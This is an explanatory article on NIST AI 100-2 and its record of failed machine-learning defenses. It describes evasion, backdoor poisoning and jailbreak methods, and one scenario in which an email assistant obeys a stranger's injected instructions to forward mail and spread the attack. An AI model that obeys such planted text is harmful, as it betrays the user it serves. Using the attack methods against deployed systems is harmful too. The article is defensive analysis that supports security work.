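# NIST AI 100-2: the US taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and its record of failed defenses

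## What is NIST AI 100-2, and what does it admit about defenses?

NIST AI 100-2 is a report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It classifies attacks on artificial intelligence systems and reviews proposed defenses. Its field is adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and of defenses against them. For example, a road-sign reader learns to recognize stop signs from patterns in many labeled photographs rather than from a written rule. A person who tampers with the photographs, or later with the sign itself, can make the system misread the sign without breaking into any computer.

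NIST AI 100-2 has two finished editions. NIST numbered the 2024 edition E2023, although it came out in January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The 2025 edition, a revision numbered E2025, followed in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). Both use "mitigation" for what most people would call a defense, meaning any measure to prevent an attack or limit its harm.

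NIST AI 100-2 is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. Its guidance is voluntary and, according to a footnote, has no legal force. It does not recommend how much risk an organization should accept, because the answer depends too much on the application. It also excludes conventional attacks on the computers that run a model, which existing cybersecurity taxonomies cover, and unintended failures such as inaccuracy.

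NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy, and reading it as a record of failed defenses is an interpretation. The text gives some support for that reading, since one of the aims Vassilev and colleagues list in the 2025 edition is to outline the limitations of widely used defenses so that organizations know about them.

### Editions and authors

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a draft forerunner of the report, NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, and was still reviewing comments on it in December 2020. The draft's stated purpose was to inform later standards by establishing "a common language", and the later reports repeat this almost word for word.

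On March 8, 2023, NIST published a new public draft, Oprea and Vassilev (2023), and took comments until the end of September. Alina Oprea is a professor at Northeastern University, and Apostol Vassilev is a computer scientist at NIST. Among other things, NIST asked commenters which recent defenses were likely to "withstand the test of time". Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that is now part of Cisco, joined them for the 2024 edition. Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which sat within NIST, and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute joined for the 2025 edition. Both institutes are government bodies set up to study the risks of advanced AI.

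NIST announced with the 2025 edition that it planned to update the report annually, but the next version took nearly twenty months. On November 9, 2026, NIST published a draft by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by December 18. The abstract is nearly the same as in 2025, except that "SI", for "Super Intelligence", replaces "AI". The more important change is the draft's focus, which NIST (2026) described in its notice to subscribers as attacks on agents, meaning software that calls a model repeatedly and lets it use tools. Until NIST finishes the draft, the 2025 edition is the latest final version.

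### Five dimensions of an attack

The taxonomy classifies each attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge.

The taxonomy classifies AI systems as predictive or generative. Predictive systems, such as image classifiers and spam filters, output a label or a number. Generative systems produce text, images or other content, and include the large language models behind chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues observed in 2025 that predictive systems still dominated industrial use.

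During training, an attacker can mount a poisoning attack by tampering with the training data or the model itself so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which causes misbehavior only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Once the model is in use, an attacker can mount an evasion attack by changing an input, then called an adversarial example, so that the model gives a wrong output. Privacy attacks, which extract restricted information from a model, also occur mainly at this stage. Two further classes apply to generative AI. In a direct prompting attack, the system's user attacks it through what they type. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

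Three of the attacker's possible goals come from ordinary computer security:

- **Availability:** the attacker keeps other people from timely and reliable use of the system, for example by sending inputs that cost it unusual amounts of energy and time.
- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce the outputs that the attacker wants.
- **Privacy:** the attacker obtains restricted information about the training data or about the model. Membership inference, for instance, reveals whether a given record was in the training set. Security specialists would more often call this goal a breach of confidentiality.

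The 2025 edition has a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which applies only to generative AI. An attacker with this goal tries to get around the restrictions that developers have increasingly built into their models to prevent harmful use. In its place, the 2024 edition had "abuse", a different kind of attack. NIST's press release of January 4, 2024, described abuse attacks as planting false information in a legitimate source that an AI system then absorbs.

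NIST AI 100-2 lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the inputs to the finished model, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Backdoor poisoning normally requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker must first plant the trigger and then present it. But in NIST's release, Oprea called most of the attacks in the 2024 edition "fairly easy to mount" and gave poisoning as an example, where control of a few dozen training samples can be enough.

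NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the architecture. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but they justify it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also include adaptive attacks in this category, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and they consider these attacks the most practical. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may know, for instance, a model's architecture but not its parameters. These distinctions matter for any claim that a defense works, since a defense that stops attackers who don't know about it can still fail against one who has studied it.

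Stickers on a stop sign make a convenient example. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eykholt and others put black and white stickers on road signs and so defeated a classifier that was meant to recognize them. Such an attack has to work on a physical object that a camera sees under varying conditions, which is harder than altering a digital image. On the five dimensions it comes out like this:

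| Dimension | Choices in the taxonomy | Stickers on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative AI | Predictive: an image classifier |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy; also misuse for generative AI | Integrity: the system misreads the sign |
| Capabilities | Six, from control of training data to query access | Control of the inputs to the finished model |
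| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | White-box: the attacker uses the model's own parameters to design the stickers |

The same stickers could fall under a different class of attack, depending on how the attacker got them to fool the model. If the attacker could not see inside the model and found a working pattern by trying many images and observing the model's outputs, the attack would be black-box evasion. If the attacker had added photographs of stickered stop signs to the training set, labeled as speed limit signs, it would be a backdoor attack with the sticker as the trigger. Someone who saw only the sign at the roadside could not tell which attack had occurred, though the defenses differ. Inspecting the training data might expose a backdoor but would not stop an evasion attack.

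### The index of attack identifiers

The 2025 edition opens with an index that numbers each attack so that readers can cite it and find its defenses. NISTAML.01 covers availability violations, .02 integrity, .03 privacy and .04 misuse. Supply chain attacks, which are a route into a system more than a goal, come under .05. Individual attacks have three-digit numbers, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and .025 for black-box evasion.

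The numbering is not entirely consistent. Indirect prompt injection keeps one number, .015, under three different goals, while model poisoning has three numbers, .011, .026 and .051, depending on the heading. NIST's catalog entry for the edition has listed an error on the index's first page since June 2025. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by the edition's first-named author, mixes the name of a goal with the number for prompt injection when it cites "Misuse Violations NISTAML.018". These problems matter little when using the index to look things up, but they would cause more trouble for anyone who wanted to count incidents by number.

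### Defenses without proofs

Both editions concede in their introductions that defenses are limited, and they compare machine learning with cryptography to explain why. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in the 2024 edition that modern cryptography relies on algorithms that are secure in an information-theoretic sense, which means that an attacker lacks the information to break them however much computing power is available. Engineers then have only to implement the algorithms well, which is "no small task". The widely used machine learning algorithms have no such security proofs, and theorists have begun to publish impossibility results, which prove limits on what widely used defenses can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that many of the advances in defense "tend to be empirical and limited in nature". Empirical here means that someone tested the defense against certain attacks and it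 held.

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues keep that 2024 sentence about the evidence behind the defenses, and add that developers adopt them "because they appear to work in practice", not because anyone has proved them secure. Many of the defenses therefore "may themselves be vulnerable to new discoveries and evolutions in attacker techniques". This means a buyer or regulator cannot infer from a good test result today that a defense will stop an attack somebody invents next year.

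The comparison overstates the security of cryptography. Information-theoretic security is rare in practice. The one-time pad has it, but the ciphers that protect ordinary web traffic depend on the unproven assumption that certain problems are too hard to compute. NIST AI 100-2 changed "relies" in 2024 to "often relies" in 2025, apparently for this reason, and added a gloss about formal proof "under certain conditions". A weaker contrast still holds. Cryptographers can usually name the few assumptions on which a system's security rests, and specialists have spent decades trying to break them. Most defenses in machine learning have no similar basis. The exceptions are certified defenses, which carry a mathematical guarantee against a precisely stated class of attacks, and they are one reason NIST AI 100-2 uses "many" and not "all".

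Vassilev was blunter in NIST's release on the 2024 edition. He said the available defenses "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks" and invited researchers to come up with better ones. He said securing AI algorithms involves theoretical problems that nobody has solved, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." The release also gives a practical reason why no foolproof protection exists: training datasets are far too large for people to monitor and filter.

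Vassilev has since worked on the theory himself. His May 2026 paper in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that keep a model from answering forbidden requests. The theorem covers any checker that accepts a proof only when the checker can verify it and the statement it proves is true. For every such checker, there is a true statement about the prompts a policy forbids that has no proof the checker will accept. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompt through. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

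That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Vassilev proves that the checker cannot verify a particular statement about the length of the programs that output a given prompt, but that statement does not concern whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without determining whether it is harmful. For example, a system that refused every prompt would let no attack through, though it would be useless. The more modest admission in the 2025 edition does not depend on the theorem. Neither does Vassilev's accompanying advice in NIST's announcement, which is to keep searching for prompts that break the system, update the guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

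## Which defenses for predictive AI failed, and which does the report still back?

Evasion has the best-documented history of failed defenses. Vassilev and colleagues base their account of it in the 2025 edition on three studies in which researchers attacked published defenses again. Nearly all of those defenses were for image classifiers. The researchers measure an attack by how much it changes the image, mostly using either the largest change to any one pixel value (the L∞ distance) or the straight-line distance over all the pixel values together (the L2 distance). A defense succeeds if the model's answer stays correct for every change below some limit, usually set so low that a person wouldn't notice the change.

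### Three studies of broken defenses

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. A detector tries to notice and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. They tested the detectors against attackers who did not know a detector existed, attackers who knew the method but not the trained detector's parameters, and attackers who knew everything about the detector. The images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

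Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against attackers who did not know a detector was in use. The developers had often tested with quick, weak attacks. One detector, which examines the inner layers of the network, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, but also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked only because the border pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always exactly zero and the usual attacks changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the difference between ordinary and adversarial images disappeared.

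Attackers with full knowledge of the system beat all ten detectors. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The best detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. It forced attackers to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much as an undefended network did, but people still could not see the changes.

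Even a strong attack can give a misleading result. Most white-box attacks follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. The developers of all nine argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance with a processing step that has no usable derivative or with random changes to the image. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find the adversarial examples, so the defense scores very well even though they all still exist.

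Athalye and colleagues worked around the spoiled gradients, breaking six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The developers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The two defenses they could not break both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels.

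By 2020 nearly all developers were testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. In one case Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers had done everything right and expected the defense to hold. It failed, and the developers' test had missed the weakness because their attack wasted effort on fooling all of the system's detectors when only one mattered.

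The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for defenses that include adversarial training. The attacker may change each pixel value by about 3% of its range.

| Defense | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel value into a row of on-off steps | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All: keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
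| ME-Net: deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training: one detector per class, in the stronger of two versions | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for plain adversarial training under the same limit. All four of these more elaborate defenses did worse, probably because their developers had trained them against attacks that were too weak.

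The thirteen defenses of 2020 can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. The nine from ICLR are a better sample because they cover every accepted paper of their kind. Neither study shows that the underlying ideas are worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues explicitly say that some could help.

This work led to the rule that researchers should finish a defense first and then attack it with full knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, calls an evaluation without such adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that assembles these attacks from reusable parts, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate them was too strong. On ten of 24 defenses, the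 tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Such a tool makes a weak test less likely, but it can still miss an attack that needs a new idea.

### Why detection is not an easier problem

Developers had turned to detection because it looked easier than correct classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved the two are closely linked. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2.

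If the detector accepts an image, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds because the original image is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

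For a neural network, this search would take far too long to be practical. Vassilev and colleagues leave out that limitation, and the factor of two, when they describe detection as "equivalent to robust classification". Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. It does not prove that detection is impossible. Some evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, so even a very slow one would be a breakthrough. The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%.

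The proof needs a true distance between images. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which is not a true distance, so the proof does not settle whether a detector could catch stickers on a stop sign.

### Adversarial training, smoothing and verification

Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have "proven to be resilient" against evasion: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. These approaches give very different kinds of assurance.

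Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make its average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training adds a contest inside that process. For each example x with label y, the trainer looks for the allowed change δ that hurts the model most, and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the error on the changed example:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

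Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with an attack. Training with a stronger attack produces a more robust model. The method guarantees nothing, but it has survived years of attempts to break it. By 2021, the best models trained this way kept about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The method takes a lot of computation, because every round of training includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes bounded by a different measure.

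Randomized smoothing does come with a proof. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so the vote can change only a little. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any alteration whose L2 distance is below

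R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The defender has to estimate pA and pB from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. More noise increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also makes the image harder to recognize, which lowers pA.

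A radius of 0.64 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of the three color values by half the range moves the image by about 17. The certificate does not cover such a sticker, or rotations and other edits that move the image further than the radius. It also does not cover poisoning, which happens before the classifier is finished and can be certified. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

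A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and others on certified defenses. The attack makes changes that are larger than the certified radius but still look natural, and the system then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The theorem still holds, but a user who took the certificate as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image would be mistaken.

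Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to check a trained network. One early system, Reluplex, uses a solver to search a set of allowed changes to the input for one that alters the network's answer, or to prove that there is none. Another, AI2, follows a whole region of possible inputs through the layers at once. It is faster, but because it tracks a somewhat larger region than the true one, it can fail to confirm that a robust network is robust. Verification gives a firm answer within the limits it checks, but it doesn't by itself make a weak network stronger. It also takes a lot of computation, handles only certain mathematical operations and scales badly. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even in avionics and cryptography, which have long used formal methods, engineers apply them mainly where regulations require it.

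These limits remained in May 2026. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to larger models, and the certified radii from smoothing are typically too small to cover even changes that people cannot see. No defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

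### What robustness costs, and how to compare defenses

Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent", but the proof covers only certain tasks. Tsipras and others showed in 2019 that any classifier must make the trade-off on those tasks, and Tramèr's theorem extends their result to detectors. For other tasks, the evidence is that robust models have so far tended to lose accuracy on clean data. They can also become less fair.

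The 2025 edition recommends plotting accuracy against robustness and discarding any model that another model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The remaining models form a Pareto front. There is no purely mathematical way to choose among them, and a spam filter and a system that reads road signs may reasonably end up at different points on the front.

Such a plot needs comparable numbers, and Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Even the claims for the nine ICLR defenses covered three image datasets that differed widely in difficulty. Tramèr wrote in 2021 that classifiers already had strong guidelines and benchmarks but detectors did not, so the complaint fits detectors better. Vassilev and colleagues also want researchers to try to break their own defenses before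 publishing them, but they concede that this is slow and difficult, which helps explain why weak tests persist.

### Poisoning

Poisoning that ruins a model's overall accuracy is fairly easy to notice because standard performance metrics drop. Backdoors and attacks on a few chosen inputs are harder to notice because they leave those metrics almost unchanged. Most defenses try to find the poisoned examples before training or the damage afterward, and NIST AI 100-2 reports gaps in both approaches.

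Data cleaning relies on poisoned examples looking different from the rest, and it works best when the attacker has inserted many of them. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the labels are correct, so there are no mislabeled examples to find. Such an attack is realistic in malware detection, since anyone can submit files to the services that collect them, and antivirus tools then assign the labels. Severi and others found that two well-known cleaning methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

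Other defenses inspect the finished model and try to reconstruct the trigger. They generally assume a fixed pattern, but newer triggers spread across the whole image or change with the input. Khaddaj and others showed that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. They built a defense that depends on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature.

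In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. A malicious participant can send a harmful update. Developers have designed aggregation rules to detect and exclude such updates, but attackers have bypassed them by keeping their updates within the bounds the rules accept. Limiting the size of each update and adding noise help to some extent, but usually make the model less accurate.

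The most pessimistic finding is Jagielski and others' proof that, under certain assumptions about how the model learns, no defense can stop subpopulation poisoning. In these attacks, the attacker targets one group within the data, such as applicants of a certain age and occupation. They are hard to stop partly because a small group may have an unusual pattern for legitimate reasons. A defender who deletes every such pattern will make the model fail on real minorities, but keeping them all lets poison through. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures as well, such as controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from.

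Some defenses against poisoning have proven guarantees. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it. If 100 models vote 70 to 30, an attacker who adds fewer than 20 examples cannot change the result. That guarantee would not cover a few dozen poisoned examples, which Oprea considered enough for some attacks. Each model also learns from only a hundredth of the data.

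### Differential privacy

The strongest guarantee in the 2025 edition concerns privacy. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's record, and the limit holds whatever method the attacker uses, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

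Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ.

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the distance between images. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In machine learning, the usual method limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise during training.

Differential privacy directly bounds membership inference and also protects against the reconstruction of individual records. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts with even odds that a person's record is in the dataset can never become more than about 52% sure when ε = 0.1, or 73% sure when ε = 1.

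Differential privacy protects individual records but not the model itself, so an attacker can still send queries and use the answers to build a working copy. It also does not hide facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain disease, because removing one record hardly changes that share. Several research groups tested it against attacks that extract such facts and reported negative results.

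Ma and others proposed differential privacy as a defense against poisoning too, since it limits the influence of any single record, including a poisoned one. But the protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. For a group of k records, the privacy parameter ε becomes k times ε, so with ε = 1 and 30 poisoned records it is 30, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

Large values of ε also occur without any attack, because stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes results less accurate. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 Census, with ε = 19.61, after a large study of how well attackers could reconstruct individual records from its published statistics. At that value, e^ε is about 330 million and the upper limit on an attacker's certainty is above 99.9999%, so the formula alone guarantees almost no privacy.

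The Census may not have exposed anyone. The figure is a total for many published tables, and the formula describes the worst case, so the real leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it with privacy audits, in which testers plant recognizable fake records in the data and then try to detect them in the output. An audit can show that a system leaks at least a certain amount, but a better attack might extract more.

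## What does the report say about prompt injection, and what changed in 2025?

Unlike an image classifier, which performs one fixed task, a language model takes its task from the text it reads. The developer's instructions, the user's question, and any documents or web pages the application adds all reach the model as one continuous text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems of language model applications to this mixing of instructions and data in a single channel. An attacker who can put text where the model expects data can try to make the model follow it as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

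Both editions compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will carry it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. A developer can tell the model which parts of the text to follow, but that instruction is also text, and the model has only been trained to follow it. In 2026, prompt injection was still at the top of the latest list of risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

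### Who attacks and who is harmed

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's user. An attack meant to get material that the developer has blocked is called a jailbreak. Other direct attacks try to extract hidden text, such as the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which some companies regard as a trade secret. In one study, a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of such prompts. The 2024 edition reported that result for all the models and datasets in the study, but the 2025 edition reported it only for "certain" ones. Direct attacks harm the developer, or other people if the user misuses the output.

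In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the system will read and may never use the system directly. The victim is often the user. Suppose Maria has an assistant that answers questions about her inbox and can search and send email. A stranger sends her a message containing instructions for the assistant, perhaps in invisible text. When Maria asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's message and may treat the instructions as hers.

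The stranger's message could violate availability by telling the assistant to finish a long task before every answer or not to use the search function. It could violate integrity by making the assistant misreport another email or recommend a fraudulent website, or violate privacy by having it forward certain emails to the stranger. In the worst case, the assistant sends similar messages to everyone in Maria's contact list, and the attack spreads to their assistants like a computer worm. Greshake and others described most of these possibilities in 2023. By then, researchers had shown some attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Bing Chat, including one that made it deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

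### What changed between the editions

The 2025 edition rearranged most of the material on generative AI.

| Part | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, attacks by the user | "Direct prompt injection" covers them all | "Direct prompting attack" covers them all, with direct prompt injection as one kind |
| 3.3, defenses | Training, prompt formatting, detection | By life-cycle stage: training, evaluation, deployment; then measures that assume the attack succeeds |
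| 3.4, indirect injection | Availability, integrity, privacy, abuse | Availability, integrity, privacy |
| 3.5 and 3.6 | No such sections | Security of agents; benchmarks |
| 4, discussion | Includes open and closed models | Drops that topic; adds sections on evaluation and risk management |

The broader name for attacks by the user is an improvement, because many jailbreaks do not override anyone's instructions. For example, a user can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt. But Vassilev and colleagues do not apply the distinction consistently. They discuss defenses against "direct prompt injection" where they evidently mean all direct prompting attacks. They also define a jailbreak as a direct attack but then list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection.

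The "abuse" category in the 2024 edition covered more than the false information mentioned in NIST's press release. It included users who get a model to write propaganda or malware, and third parties who turn someone else's assistant against that person. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced it with a narrower category, "misuse enablement", and moved fraud, malicious links and self-spreading messages to integrity. A stranger who makes Maria's assistant recommend a fraudulent website therefore commits abuse under the 2024 edition and an integrity violation under the 2025 one.

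The 2024 edition mentioned agents only as one item in a list. The 2025 edition gives them their own section, which is only two paragraphs long and mainly makes the point that an injection can do more harm when the model has tools. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code of their choice or send data out of the system where the agent works. Vassilev and colleagues described research on agent security as still in its early stages. The benchmarks they list include AgentDojo, which measures whether data returned by a tool can divert an agent to a malicious task. NIST's November 2026 draft has a separate index of attacks on agents.

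The 2024 edition discussed whether developers should be allowed to release powerful models for anyone to download. It gave two precedents. Society accepts that anyone can use strong cryptography, but it does not allow open access to genetic engineering. The edition took no side and urged people to settle the matter before models became too powerful. The 2025 edition discusses open models only in technical terms, noting that attackers can retrain them to remove their refusals or use them to develop attacks that also work on closed models. It also dropped a boxed warning to use chatbots only with an "abundance of caution and continuous monitoring" where people must be able to trust the chatbots' answers.

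Vassilev and colleagues judged defenses against direct prompt injection more harshly in 2025 than in 2024, but not defenses against indirect injection. In 2024, they wrote that defenses against direct injection provide "a measure of protection but not full immunity". They said much the same of defenses against indirect injection and added that no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" existed. In 2025, they called current models "highly vulnerable" to direct injection but still wrote only that defenses against indirect injection "do not offer full protection".

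The evidence for "highly vulnerable" is narrower than the wording suggests. Vassilev and colleagues cite two works from spring 2024, a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and others and a set of tests by the UK institute. The "current" models were therefore about a year old when the edition came out, and the attacks were mainly jailbreaks. The milder wording on indirect injection does not mean anyone had found those attacks easier to stop.

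### The defenses and their limits

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can include known attacks in the training. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. First, a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can make these aims conflict, for instance by asking it to play a role. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training, so a model may understand a harmful request in a rare language but fail to refuse it. Attackers have also broken models trained specifically to resist jailbreaks.

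Some training addresses the single channel directly. In an instruction hierarchy, the model learns to rank the sources of its text, with the developer above the user and the user above a web page or an email, and to follow the higher source when they conflict. Another method marks untrusted text, for example with tags, and instructs the model to treat it as data. NIST AI 100-2 gives no separate limit for either method beyond its general verdict. Both have the same weakness because the model has only learned to respect the ranking or the tags, and nothing forces it to. A third approach filters instructions out of retrieved text before it reaches the model. This is hard with email because ordinary messages are full of instructions, such as a request to send some figures by Friday.

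Detection models check the input or the output and stop the exchange if they classify it as harmful. Attackers can fool the detector too, and its failures may be correlated with those of the model it protects. This could well happen if the two models are similar and were trained on similar data. If each model misses 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both models miss the same attacks.

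An application can also rewrite the user's text before the model sees it, by paraphrasing it or by dividing it differently into the small units the model reads. This costs money and can make the answers worse. SmoothLLM, which adapts randomized smoothing, runs the model once on each of several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. This may also lower the quality of the output. Both methods probably help most against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters and least against a persuasive request in plain language.

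Testing before release can show how vulnerable a model is, but it may miss what attackers with more "time, resourcing, or luck" would find, and the results go out of date as new attacks appear. After release, a company can monitor use, ban malicious users and verify identities. These measures suit direct attacks, but in an indirect attack the misbehaving account belongs to the victim, so the company would be banning Maria. Companies can also limit the number of queries or the detail in the answers, though this also restricts legitimate users.

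Other measures are meant to limit what a successful attacker can gain. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, though the model may then generalize less well and become worse at recognizing harmful content. They can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" such material, but attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned data. Watermarks can help people trace what a model wrote, but no watermark is robust in all circumstances, and researchers have proved limits on how robust one can be. These measures wouldn't help Maria much, since forwarding an email requires no dangerous knowledge.

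### Designing for a model that attackers can subvert

Because these defenses don't stop every attack, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people can reach it. The designer should expect the model to leak any sensitive data it can access and to take any harmful action available to it. The closest advice in the 2024 edition was a remark in the discussion chapter about "controlled model gateways" and other cybersecurity mechanisms. The 2025 edition lists designing for a malicious model output among the defenses against both kinds of attack.

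One way to do this is to use several models with different permissions, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In Maria's case, one model would read incoming mail but could not send any, and another could send mail but would never see the text of a stranger's message. Ordinary software would pass material between them, so the second model could tell the software to display the first model's summary without reading it. The stranger's instructions could still corrupt the summary but could not reach the model that forwards email, so the design protects Maria's privacy better than the integrity of what she reads.

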